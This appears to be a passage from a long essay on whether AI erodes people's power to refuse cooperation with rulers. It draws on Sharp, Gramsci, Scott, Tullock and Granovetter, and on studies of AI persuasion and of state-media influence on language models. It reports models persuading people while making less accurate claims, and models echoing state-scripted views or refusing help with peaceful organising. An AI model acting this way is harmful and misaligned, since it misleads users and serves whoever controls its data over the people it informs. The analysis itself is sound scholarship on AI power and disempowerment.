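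This power is hard to use. A nanny loses her pay as soon as she stops work, and will probably run out of money before her employer does. She works alone in someone else's house, often without a secure contract, and a single nanny who stays away is easy to replace. Acting together would solve the problem of replacement, but that is difficult too. It also takes time for people to see what they could do. Piven points out that the big protests of the Great Depression began several years after the crash, and says that most of the time poor people do not protest. When they do win concessions, governments often withdraw some of them once the protests have died down.

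She chose examples that succeeded, so they show that refusal from below can work, but not how often it does. In some cases, the actions of elites also helped. She writes that American crowds were powerful in the 1770s partly because colonial elites had fallen out with the British crown, which weakened the state.

In one of Piven's cases, unemployed workers in Argentina had no work to withhold, so they blocked roads. She credits them with forcing the government to introduce unemployment payments. People whom nobody needs as workers can therefore still exert pressure by disrupting what others do. Unlike a strike, though, a roadblock works only as long as the police are unable or unwilling to clear it.

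Piven argues that globalisation increases the potential for this kind of power, while Mau thinks that cheap transport strengthens employers, because a company with rebellious workers can move production or change suppliers. Both effects seem real. Long supply chains give more groups of workers the chance to stop production, but they also make it easier to do without any one group. Globalisation therefore helps workers who control a port with no alternative, but probably weakens those who sew shirts.

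### Rulers whose aims do not require their subjects

An objection to Sharp from 1975 anticipates much of the worry about AI. Lipsitz and Kritzer (1975), in *Unconventional Approaches to Conflict Resolution*, reviewed his theory alongside Erik Erikson's study of Gandhi. McGuinness reports that they asked what a ruler is trying to achieve and described two cases in which he could succeed without his subjects' cooperation. In one, he wants a sparsely populated territory or its resources and can kill or displace the inhabitants. In the other, he occupies a densely populated country but brings in enough of his own people to outnumber and control the inhabitants.

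In both cases the ruler still depends on settlers, soldiers and officials. Sharp could therefore say that his theory still holds, with the cooperation coming from a different group. But as McGuinness told Randle, the victims cannot directly make the soldiers stop cooperating.

AI could make both cases more common. The first has applied mainly to land and minerals, because most other things a ruler wants, such as crops, manufactured goods or a working tax office, have required people to produce them. If machines could produce them, a ruler could want a whole modern economy without its people, as earlier conquerors wanted land without its inhabitants. The second has been rare because it takes so many people, and robots could take their place.

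### The cost of a strike

Whether a strike succeeds depends on both how much the workers need their wages and how much the employer needs their work. Suppose a firm's daily output is worth 100, its workers can strike for ten days, and the concession they demand would cost the employer 300. If the workers produce 80 percent of the output, the strike costs the employer 800, and he gives way. If machines have taken over most of the work and the workers produce only 10 percent, the strike costs him 100, and he waits for it to end. The second strike fails because the employer needs the workers less, while they need their wages just as much as before.

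The break-even point is 30 percent. Above that, ten days without the workers cost the employer more than the concession.

Economic compulsion enters the calculation through the length of the strike. If the workers have no savings and must return after two days, the costs fall as follows:

| Share of output the workers produce | Cost of a ten-day strike | Cost of a two-day strike |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
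| 10% | 100 | 20 |

Workers who can hold out for only two days lose whether they produce 80 percent of the output or 10 percent. The Marxist critic is right that these workers had little power for AI to take away, at least over a demand of this size. But the fall from 160 to 20 still matters, because they could previously have won a concession that cost the employer 100 and now cannot.

The example assumes that the machines keep running without the workers. If the remaining 10 percent includes the only people who can repair them, a stoppage could soon halt all production. The example also holds total output constant. If automation raised output to 1,000 a day and the workers still produced a tenth of it, a ten-day strike would cost the employer 1,000 and the workers would win. Their leverage depends on the value of what they can withhold, and their share of output is a good guide to that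 value only while total output stays roughly the same. However, the employer saves the strikers' wages, which weakens the workers' position by making it cheaper to wait than in the example.

### Disempowerment without a tyrant

Forethought's version of the dissolution thesis involves a leader who sets out to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence without anyone planning to seize power. They first released the argument in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

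"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states run on human participation. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed, because a system that relies on people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. If AI gradually replaces human work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure its citizens are represented.

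Competition plays the role here that the plotter plays in the Forethought report. A company that keeps its human staff while its rivals use something cheaper will lose business, and a government that holds back may fall behind other states. Employers face the same pressure in Marxist accounts of capitalism. Because the argument assumes very little about anyone's choices, a structural critic cannot easily dismiss it as voluntarist.

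It also changes the second premise of the dissolution thesis. In Sharp's theory, people check rulers by refusing to cooperate. In this version, being needed can protect people even if they never think of refusing, because neglecting them would be expensive. Evidence that workers seldom strike therefore does little to weaken it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback process in their scenario makes the problem worse, whereas in history people have noticed what a technology was doing to them and organised against it. People who expect AI to make them powerless might even react before it does, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. He calls this possible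 upheaval a "social singularity".

Timing makes this a serious objection. In the strike example, workers who still produce 80 percent of output can win concessions that they won't be able to win once they produce 10 percent. If they foresee the change, they could use their leverage while they have it, perhaps to secure part ownership of the machines or a legal right to an income.

Jedlička gives no estimate of how likely this is, and treats his historical comparisons as illustrations. Marx's experience is a reason for caution. According to Mau, Marx expected the financial crisis of 1857 to bring revolution, but it didn't. He came to think that crises tend to strengthen employers, because unemployment rises and people who still have jobs accept lower pay. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might be angrier than before but less able to do anything about it. Opposition would therefore have to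 come early, when many people would still doubt it was necessary.

### The comparison with oil states

The comparison with oil states, which Forethought and others make, assumes that governments serve people partly because they tax people's work. As AI takes over that work, this revenue would shrink.

In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

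(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. Suppose ε is 1. If capital receives 40 percent of income, the government can raise at most about 38 percent of national income from labour. If capital receives 90 percent, the maximum falls to about 9 percent. As capital's share approaches 100 percent, the maximum approaches zero, so the government has to raise revenue from other sources.

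Norway is a counterexample. *When capital buys intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts it with Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money has reached ordinary citizens. Norway has spent its oil money on generous public services. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its politicians still needed votes afterwards. Piven similarly describes elections as making people at the top depend on a resource that nearly everyone has. Votes keep their value when machines take over people's jobs, but they bind a ruler only if officials and soldiers enforce the result. A strike does not depend on enforcers in this way.

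Norway therefore shows that a state can have a large income from resources and still serve its citizens. It is weaker evidence that a state would serve citizens whose work it did not need, because most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages. Oil states in general need far more labour than a state would under the AI argument. The Gulf monarchies, for example, employ millions of foreign workers, whom they can deport for causing trouble.

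An oil state can also depend heavily on a small group of workers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's exports, which helped to bring down the Shah. They were a tiny part of the workforce, but the government's revenue depended on their work. A state that drew its revenue from AI would depend on workers in this way only if its data centres and power stations needed people who could refuse to run them.

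Irwin and colleagues propose to replace the lost revenue with a tax on the use of AI models. This could keep a government solvent and fund public services, but it would not restore the government's need for its citizens' work. The tax would fall on final consumption, so the government would have some interest in people having money to spend, but that interest is weak if the government first has to give them the money.

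### How much labour AI has replaced

Mass unemployment had not arrived by late 2026, and the clearest sign of displacement was among people early in their careers. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, and report that unemployment rose by 16 percent among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, with no change for experienced workers. But the study measured a relative fall in these young people's employment in such occupations, which is not the same as a rise in unemployment, since some of them will have found other work. Irwin and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

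They also cite a 2026 White House report that credits AI investment with adding 1.3 percent to American GDP in the first half of 2025. This figure measures spending on AI, much of it on buildings and equipment, and does not show how much work AI systems had taken over.

If the employment pattern is real, AI has so far mostly affected people with little leverage. An employer who hires fewer trainees still depends on experienced staff, and a strike by them would cost about as much as before. But a loss of leverage may not show up in employment figures, because in Marx's account the reserve of labour weakens workers through the threat of replacement. Workers who believe that a machine could do their jobs may demand less even while they all still have jobs.

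During Britain's industrial revolution, output per worker rose quickly between about 1790 and 1830 while real wages stagnated, a period economists call Engels' Pause. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, and Irwin and colleagues attribute the stagnation partly to workers' lack of bargaining power. Unions were also illegal for most of those years. Wages rose later, as factories came to employ large numbers of people. AI would repeat the stagnation but not the later rise in wages if the industries it creates need few people.

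### Whether the critique makes AI matter less

The Marxist critique implies that AI matters less for people who could never have held out long enough to win anything. Marx and Mau explain why it is an exaggeration to say that AI takes away a power all workers have always had.

The critique implies that AI could weaken workers who do have leverage more than consent theory alone suggests. Wright and Piven trace these workers' power to other people's need for their labour, which AI could end. Nothing in the theory suggests that the workers would also stop depending on employers. AI could even make them more dependent, because people with fewer alternative jobs and lower wages save less and contribute less to strike funds. They would then produce a smaller share of output and also be able to strike for fewer days.

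The second effect seems more important overall. Many workers have won higher wages, shorter hours and sometimes the vote by striking, and others have benefited from those gains without striking. A critic who thinks such victories were rare still has to explain what would replace them.

A guaranteed universal income large enough to live on would weaken economic compulsion. Wright notes that it would largely separate what people receive from what they own. In the strike example, it would let the workers stay out for a hundred days instead of ten. But if the workers produced nothing, the employer would lose nothing however long they stayed out. The workers would also depend on whoever paid the income, and the payer could threaten to stop.

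## Hegemony: how acceptance of rule is produced

Economic compulsion works whether or not workers approve of their employers. But a ruler is safer if his subjects think his rule is right, or at least that nothing else is possible. Antonio Gramsci, who led Italy's Communist Party until Mussolini's police arrested him in 1926, wrote in his prison notebooks about how rulers achieve this. In 1919 and 1920, he had watched the workers of Turin occupy their factories and lose. Fascism then won the support of a good part of the population.

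Gramsci agreed with the consent theory that modern governments usually rely more on consent than on force. In his account, though, institutions produce this consent, often over generations, and people who have grown up with it can't withdraw it just by deciding to. AI might make this consent much easier to produce. It might also let rulers stop caring whether anyone accepts them.

### How institutions produce consent

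Gramsci (1949), in *The Intellectuals*, separates "political society", meaning the state and its laws, from "civil society", meaning the bodies that people usually call private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* lists churches, schools, newspapers and associations among these private bodies. Such bodies spread a view of the world in which the existing order seems reasonable, and they can do so without intending to. For example, a village priest who preaches patience helps the landlord, even if he is thinking only of his parishioners' souls.

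Gramsci used the word "intellectual" for everyone who does this work of teaching and organising, including managers, engineers and minor officials as well as professors. He called them the dominant group's "deputies". Priests and philosophers tend to see themselves as independent of that group, which probably makes them more convincing.

Most people's outlook consists of what Gramsci called "common sense", a mixture of religion, folklore and received opinion that they rarely examine and often take for eternal truth. It tends to produce resignation. A farm labourer may think his landlord is a thief and also believe there will always be landlords. Gramsci thought common sense also contained some "good sense" drawn from practical experience, which a socialist party could build on.

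Ideas alone do not keep people's support. The Nation's *Perry Anderson's Long Goodbye* observes that leadership by consent always involves some concession to the people who are led. Gramsci expected the dominant class to give up some of its immediate interests, but held that the concessions could not extend to its control of the economy. Bismarck's Germany is a good example, though not Gramsci's own. In the 1880s the government introduced sickness insurance and old-age pensions for workers, while the owners kept their factories. It also banned socialist meetings and newspapers.

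Bans like this are the last part of the account. The state routinely uses force against people who do not consent, but it maintains its police, courts and army for the whole society, in preparation for moments when "spontaneous consent has failed". Police who can control a few thousand dissenters can't control everyone at once, so the state needs most people to obey even when no police are watching.

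Gramsci concluded that revolutionaries in the West could not copy the Russians, who had faced a strong state with little civil society. He compared Western civil society to a system of trenches. An economic crisis is like an artillery bombardment that may seem to have destroyed the whole defence but has left a second line intact. Socialists would therefore have to win over much of civil society before they took power. Sharp also wanted people to build independent organisations, but Gramsci expected the other side to control most of civil society already.

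### The force and the wages behind consent

Gramsci wrote under a prison censor and left his notebooks in fragments, so it is hard to say exactly how he thought force and consent were related. The British historian Perry Anderson, in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (1976), argued that the notebooks contain several incompatible answers. In the best-known one, the state supplies force and civil society supplies consent.

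Anderson thought this was wrong about both consent and force. Parliament is part of the state, and he considered it the main source of consent in the West, because elections persuade people that they govern themselves. He also thought that force mattered far more than its rare use suggests, and compared it to the gold that used to back paper money. People accepted banknotes every day without asking for gold, but the notes depended on it, and in a crisis people wanted the gold itself. In the same way, he argued, culture dominates political life in ordinary times, but force limits the opinions people can form and decides the outcome when consent breaks down.

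The argument was aimed at the electoral strategy of the Communist parties in Italy, France and Spain, which hoped to enter government through elections and often cited Gramsci in support. In Chile, the army had overthrown an elected socialist president three years earlier.

Anderson's claim is hard to test because a society whose members consent freely looks much like one whose members have adjusted to a force they never see. But if he is right, automating the army would affect consent too. Governments now depend for their force on people who might refuse to shoot, which gives their subjects some reason to think that resistance could succeed. If replacing those people with machines removed that reason, more subjects might come to accept the government without anyone having persuaded them.

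In *Material Bases of Consent* (1980), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that workers accept capitalism as long as they can expect to gain from it. Employers invest part of their profits, the investment raises output, and workers receive some of the increase in wages. It can therefore be rational for workers to moderate their demands, even if they have no illusions about their employers. But ideology cannot sustain their consent for long if the gains stop.

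Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100, which its workers could win as a one-off bonus. If they leave it with the employer, he invests it and output rises by 20 a year. If workers can count on half of this increase, they get 10 a year and are better off after ten years. If they expect none of it, they have no reason to forgo the bonus.

Przeworski added that workers might stick with capitalism even if they believed socialism would eventually make them richer. Owners would stop investing as soon as they expected to lose their property, so workers would have to live through a period of falling incomes first.

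This account makes acceptance look much less like a trick than Gramsci's does. It also predicts trouble for a ruler who introduces AI, because the bargain depends on today's profits paying for tomorrow's jobs. If employers invest in systems that replace their workers, the workers no longer gain from moderation, and better propaganda would not change that. The ruler could offer state payments instead, and AI might make them easy to afford. If national output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the country produces now. But the ruler could threaten to stop the payments, as he could with a universal income.

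### When power shapes what people want

Przeworski's workers know what they want and calculate how to get it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can also shape what people want. He distinguished three dimensions of power. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace illustrates them with a town where one company employs most people. The first dimension is direct, such as using money or force to change what another person does. In the second, local officials discuss only options that suit the company, because everyone realises that challenging it would be foolish. In the third, workers whom an outsider would describe as exploited and poisoned believe that the company has their interests at heart, and defend it against critics.

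The encyclopedia places Sharp's theory in the first of Lukes's dimensions of power. Sharp wrote mainly about people who already have a grievance and need the courage and organisation to act on it. The third dimension concerns people who have no grievance but would have one if they understood their situation.

This raises the problem of who decides what people's real interests are. The outsider may have different values from the workers, who might prefer a polluted town with jobs to a clean one without them. Lukes's answer was to look at what subordinate people do when they get a chance to escape, and he used the Indian caste system as an example. Many people in the lowest castes left Hinduism for religions that promised them equality, which they would not have done if they had truly accepted their place. In 1956, for instance, several hundred thousand followed the lawyer and politician B.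 R. Ambedkar into Buddhism.

The test is sensible, but in this case the result suggests that many people had never accepted their position very deeply. The test also works only when an opportunity arises, so if a ruler prevents such opportunities, nobody can tell whether his subjects are content.

In a 2006 article in the journal Theoria, Iain Atack proposed repairing the consent theory with ideas from Gramsci and Foucault. He thought Gramsci could explain where individual consent comes from by placing it within larger economic and political structures, and Foucault could add that power is present in many small relations as well as in large institutions. Atack argued that the combination would better explain both the effectiveness and the limits of nonviolent action.

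Adding Gramsci's ideas improves the theory, because Sharp lists habit and moral obligation among the reasons for obeying but says little about where they come from. It also makes the theory less encouraging, because activists who accept it have to change what people think is normal before they can expect mass refusal, and that could take decades. Foucault's ideas are harder to add. Gramsci thought that prevailing beliefs served a dominant class, which another class could replace, whereas Foucault doubted that power had a centre of this kind.

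### Dissent that rulers do not see

Gramsci and Lukes both assume that if people don't rebel, their beliefs may be part of the reason. The political scientist James Scott came to doubt this assumption through the roughly two years he spent, from 1978 to 1980, in a Malaysian rice-growing village he called Sedaka. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he described how poor villagers treated rich farmers with respect in public but called them stingy and heartless among themselves. They also worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice and quietly avoided farmers who had treated them badly.

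Their main complaint was about combine harvesters, which had recently arrived in the area and taken away much of the paid work that poor families relied on. Some of the women who transplanted rice tried to withhold their labour from farmers who used the machines. The farmers let it be known that they could bring in workers from elsewhere, and the boycott collapsed. The women, who did not believe that the new arrangement was fair or natural, lost because the farmers could replace them.

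In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott drew on slavery, serfdom and caste to argue more generally that subordinate people often act as if they accept their position because it is dangerous not to. A historian who relies on public behaviour will therefore overestimate hegemony. Scott distinguished a "thick" version of false consciousness, in which people believe their subordination is just, from a "thin" one, in which they only think it inevitable. He rejected the thick version and had more sympathy for the thin one, though he pointed out that people who had never known another social order could still imagine their own reversed.

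Scott's evidence shows that outward deference is a poor guide to belief, but not that people never believe in the order that subordinates them, because he looked for dissent mostly in societies where subordination was severe and obvious. A clerk in a prosperous democracy may sincerely accept far more of the social order than a slave did. Gramsci's concept of common sense is also consistent with the attitudes of the villagers of Sedaka, who could despise the rich without expecting to replace them.

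The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked the theory on different grounds in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They accepted that societies have dominant ideas, but argued that these mainly bind the dominant class. In their account, medieval Christianity had a weak hold on peasants but mattered more to landowning families, whose estates depended on legitimate heirs and obedient children. In early capitalism, the middle class believed in individualism and private property, while workers had their own culture and were kept subordinate mostly by economic compulsion.

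They also argued that rulers had long lacked the means to spread their ideas. A medieval church could not reach every peasant with a consistent message. Mass schooling and broadcasting later made this possible, but by then, they thought, the dominant ideas had become less coherent and the dominant class needed them less. The argument is strongest for periods before mass schooling. Since then, nationalism, which they underrated, has persuaded many ordinary people to die for their governments.

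Unlike critics of Sharp, who weaken the case that AI matters, critics of Gramsci strengthen it. If most people had absorbed their rulers' view of the world, they would seldom think of refusing, and there would be little for AI to take away. If they instead resent their rulers and are waiting for a chance to refuse, rulers have to be careful about giving them one. Scott's villagers understood perfectly well that they had a small capacity to refuse, and a machine reduced it.

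### What the persuasion experiments found

Chatbots now do some of the explaining that teachers, priests and journalists used to do. The largest experiments on how well chatbots persuade come from a group based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

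The average version moved people by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. When they contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Telling models to present facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 percent of the time under other instructions but only 62 percent under this one. False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones,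 and were more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people who were good at persuasion and had strong incentives to win. Four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters included four world champions, chose their own issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. AI still beat every group on political attitudes:

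| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seemed to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, whereas AI produced almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

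However, most of the effect on attitudes wore off. The researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

A two-point shift could decide a close election, but it falls far short of hegemony. Gramsci described beliefs that people absorb over a lifetime and seldom discuss, while these experiments measured the effect of one paid conversation about one policy. They took place in a democracy, where participants could hear opposing views the next day. None tested whether AI can make people accept a government they dislike.

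Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may also be unwilling to spend fourteen minutes discussing politics with a machine without being paid.

### How states influence what chatbots say

A government may benefit from AI when people who ask ordinary questions get answers that favour the government, even if it sends out no persuasive chatbots. Such answers are closer than persuasive chatbots to what Gramsci meant by common sense, because users may not realise that anyone has a view to promote.

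*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces one way this already happens. AI models learn from text on the internet, and governments that control the media produce a great deal of this text and remove much of what contradicts their account. In a widely used collection of Chinese web text, the researchers found more than 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. This was 1.64 percent of the total, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Most of these documents were on sites that did not belong to the government or a news outlet.

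To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained a small open model further on 6,400 articles scripted by the state. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. They also compared commercial models' answers across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the state controlled the media more tightly, answers in the local language were more favourable to the regime. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a similar pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, across 38 countries.

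The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people in some of them may write approvingly about their government for other reasons. But the training experiment makes the researchers' explanation plausible. They think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional, but worry that governments will pursue it on purpose. Small languages may be the easiest targets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur, the language of a minority that the Chinese government has detained in large numbers.

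Governments can also influence what chatbots refuse to do. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in certain political details. Models developed in China were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful demonstration in support of the government. The strictest models were not the hardest to bypass. The experiments can't show that Chinese regulation caused these patterns of refusal, because the models also differ in their data and training.

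### Cheaper acceptance or rule without it

Someone who takes Gramsci seriously could conclude that AI will leave rulers dependent on consent but make that consent easier to produce. Until now, a ruler has needed many teachers, journalists and clergy to spread his view of the world, and they could refuse. In 1942, most of Norway's teachers refused to join an organisation that Vidkun Quisling's pro-German government had created to bring fascist ideas into schools. The government arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but it had to abandon the plan. A ruler whose subjects learned from chatbots he controlled would not face such a refusal.

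The ruler would still need people's cooperation, but fewer of them would think of withholding it. He would remain vulnerable if events discredited what the chatbots told them, and Przeworski's argument suggests that falling incomes would do this fairly quickly.

A ruler's opponents can also use AI to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model that was as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o and small enough to run on a laptop. AI persuasion therefore helps a ruler most if he can restrict which models people use, which requires some coercion.

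The opposite conclusion is that AI will let rulers do without acceptance. In *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997), the Indian historian Ranajit Guha described a state that came close to this. He divided dominance into coercion and persuasion, and used the word "hegemony" only where persuasion outweighed coercion. He thought the ruling class had achieved this in Britain. The British state in India also tried to persuade, with schools, law courts and talk of improvement. But it relied mainly on coercion and never won over most of the population, and it still lasted for most of two centuries.

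The British ruled India without most Indians' acceptance, but they depended on Indian cooperation. In the early twentieth century, fewer than 200,000 Britons lived in a country of about 300 million people. Indian soldiers, policemen, clerks and landlords did the work that the British were too few to do, and Guha counted their collaboration as part of how the system worked. If AI could do those jobs, a ruler could have dominance without hegemony and with few collaborators.

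Chinese censorship gives some support to this second view. In 2013, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Liu and colleagues found a similar priority in what Chinese models refuse. If the government depended on popular approval, it would presumably censor criticism first. It seems able to tolerate a good deal of private disapproval as long as people do not organise, although it also spends heavily on propaganda and can point to decades of rising incomes.

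Which conclusion is right depends partly on how much a ruler still needs from his subjects. If he needs them to work well and to fight, grudging obedience is not enough, and he will try to win their acceptance. If machines do the work and the fighting, he needs his subjects only to stay quiet, and force or surveillance may achieve that more easily. He would still have to keep the loyalty of the people around him, including whoever runs the machines. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner thought that dominant ideas had always served mostly to secure this kind of loyalty.

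## Why people who would gain from refusing together still obey

People who reject their government's view of the world may still do what it orders. In a country where everyone wants the ruler gone and knows that he depends on their work, each person could still reason that refusing alone won't bring him down, that it may well lead to prison, and that if the others succeed, the benefits will come anyway. If everyone reasons this way, they all keep working. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if enough people acted, but each does better by leaving the risk to others.

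The objection is awkward for the consent theory because it is compatible with nearly everything Sharp said. The ruler does depend on his subjects, and nobody has deceived them about it. All they lack is a way to refuse at the same time. If that is the main obstacle, a ruler gains a great deal from any technology that keeps people from acting together, even if he still needs their work.

### The arithmetic of joining

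The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups often fail to act in their common interest even when all members agree what it is. He wrote mainly about unions and lobbies. A union wins higher wages for everyone in the plant, including workers who never paid dues, so each worker has a reason to let the others pay. Olson concluded that large groups usually have to compel people to join or offer benefits that only members receive, such as insurance.

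Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied the argument to revolts. In a simplified form, a person joins only if

Δp × B + R > C

Here Δp is how much this one person changes the chance of success, B is what the person would gain from success, R is any private reward for taking part, and C is the expected loss from taking part, including the risk of punishment.

Suppose a movement could draw on a million people, each of whom adds one-millionth to its chance of success. Each would gain 10,000 from a better government, and taking part costs 50. The expected gain from joining is 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01, far less than the cost. If all of them joined, they would gain 10 billion at a total cost of 50 million, but none of them has a reason to go first.

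Greater misery hardly changes the result. Even if the government were ten times worse, the expected gain would be only 0.1. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, thinks this part of Tullock's work has survived: we cannot tell how likely people are to overthrow their government from how deprived they are.

A private reward of just over 50, however, would be enough. Tullock therefore expected revolutionaries to seek something they could get only by taking part, such as a job in the new government. According to Econlib's account of his work, a ruthless ruler can also give individuals a personal reason not to take part, by heavily punishing those who do.

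Taken literally, the formula predicts far less protest than there is, since many people have marched with no hope of a government job. It can explain their marching if pride, anger or good company count as private rewards, and Tullock himself allowed for the entertainment value of taking part, but then it fits almost any behaviour. The formula is more useful as a reason to doubt that people will refuse simply because they would be better off without the ruler, so anyone who relies on mass refusal has to explain what else would lead people to refuse.

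Apolte's own criticism is that Tullock overlooked unintended revolutions, which can grow out of acts that require little sacrifice from each person. Some forms of refusal require this little, such as "lying flat", the Chinese expression for opting out of the competition for success. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* (2026) describes it as a form of discontent alongside public protest. It is hard for a government to arrest people for lacking ambition. But such refusal usually does the ruler little harm unless a great many people take part.

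### Granovetter's crowd of 100

In the example above, joining costs 50 however many others join. In a real crowd the cost usually falls as the crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a model on this in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person, who then joins too. He used riots as his main illustration but meant the model to cover strikes too, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

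In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

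In general, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13.

The model undermines the common inference that people who don't rebel accept their government, since a country that has been quiet for thirty years may be one person short of an uprising. It also implies that a ruler may not need to change most people's minds to prevent an uprising if he can find the few with the lowest thresholds.

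The result depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. Someone may act on impulse before enough others have joined, and so continue a chain of joining that would otherwise have stopped.

### Hidden opinions and missing organisation

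People in a dictatorship don't know one another's thresholds. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that they hide their real opinions to stay out of trouble, which he called preference falsification. Each person therefore sees a population that seems to support the government. Scott observed something similar in his Malaysian village, but Kuran's subjects deceive one another as well as their rulers. When a few people speak out and go unpunished, others learn that they are not alone, and the government's apparent support can vanish within weeks.

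Kuran's main case was Eastern Europe in 1989. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In a 1990 survey, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

If Kuran is right, it is very hard to tell in advance whether a population could refuse. His theory is hard to test for the same reason. Most of the evidence about people's private opinions comes from after the event, and someone who had cheered for the party in 1988 had good reason to say in 1990 that he had always hated it.

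In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann argued instead that the masses comply because they are "organizationally outflanked". Rulers have organisations that reach across a whole territory, while their subjects' ties are mostly local. The tenants of one estate may know and trust each other, but their landlord belongs to a class whose members correspond with one another and can call on an army, which can put down a rising in one valley before people in the next valley hear of it.

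For Mann, then, even subjects who are brave and selfless enough to ignore Tullock's arithmetic may lose. Sharp's remedy was to build independent bodies, but on Mann's account the rulers start with a long lead. (Soldiers have to coordinate a mutiny too, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that mutual fear could keep even a universally hated tyrant in power.)

### Whether people join because others do

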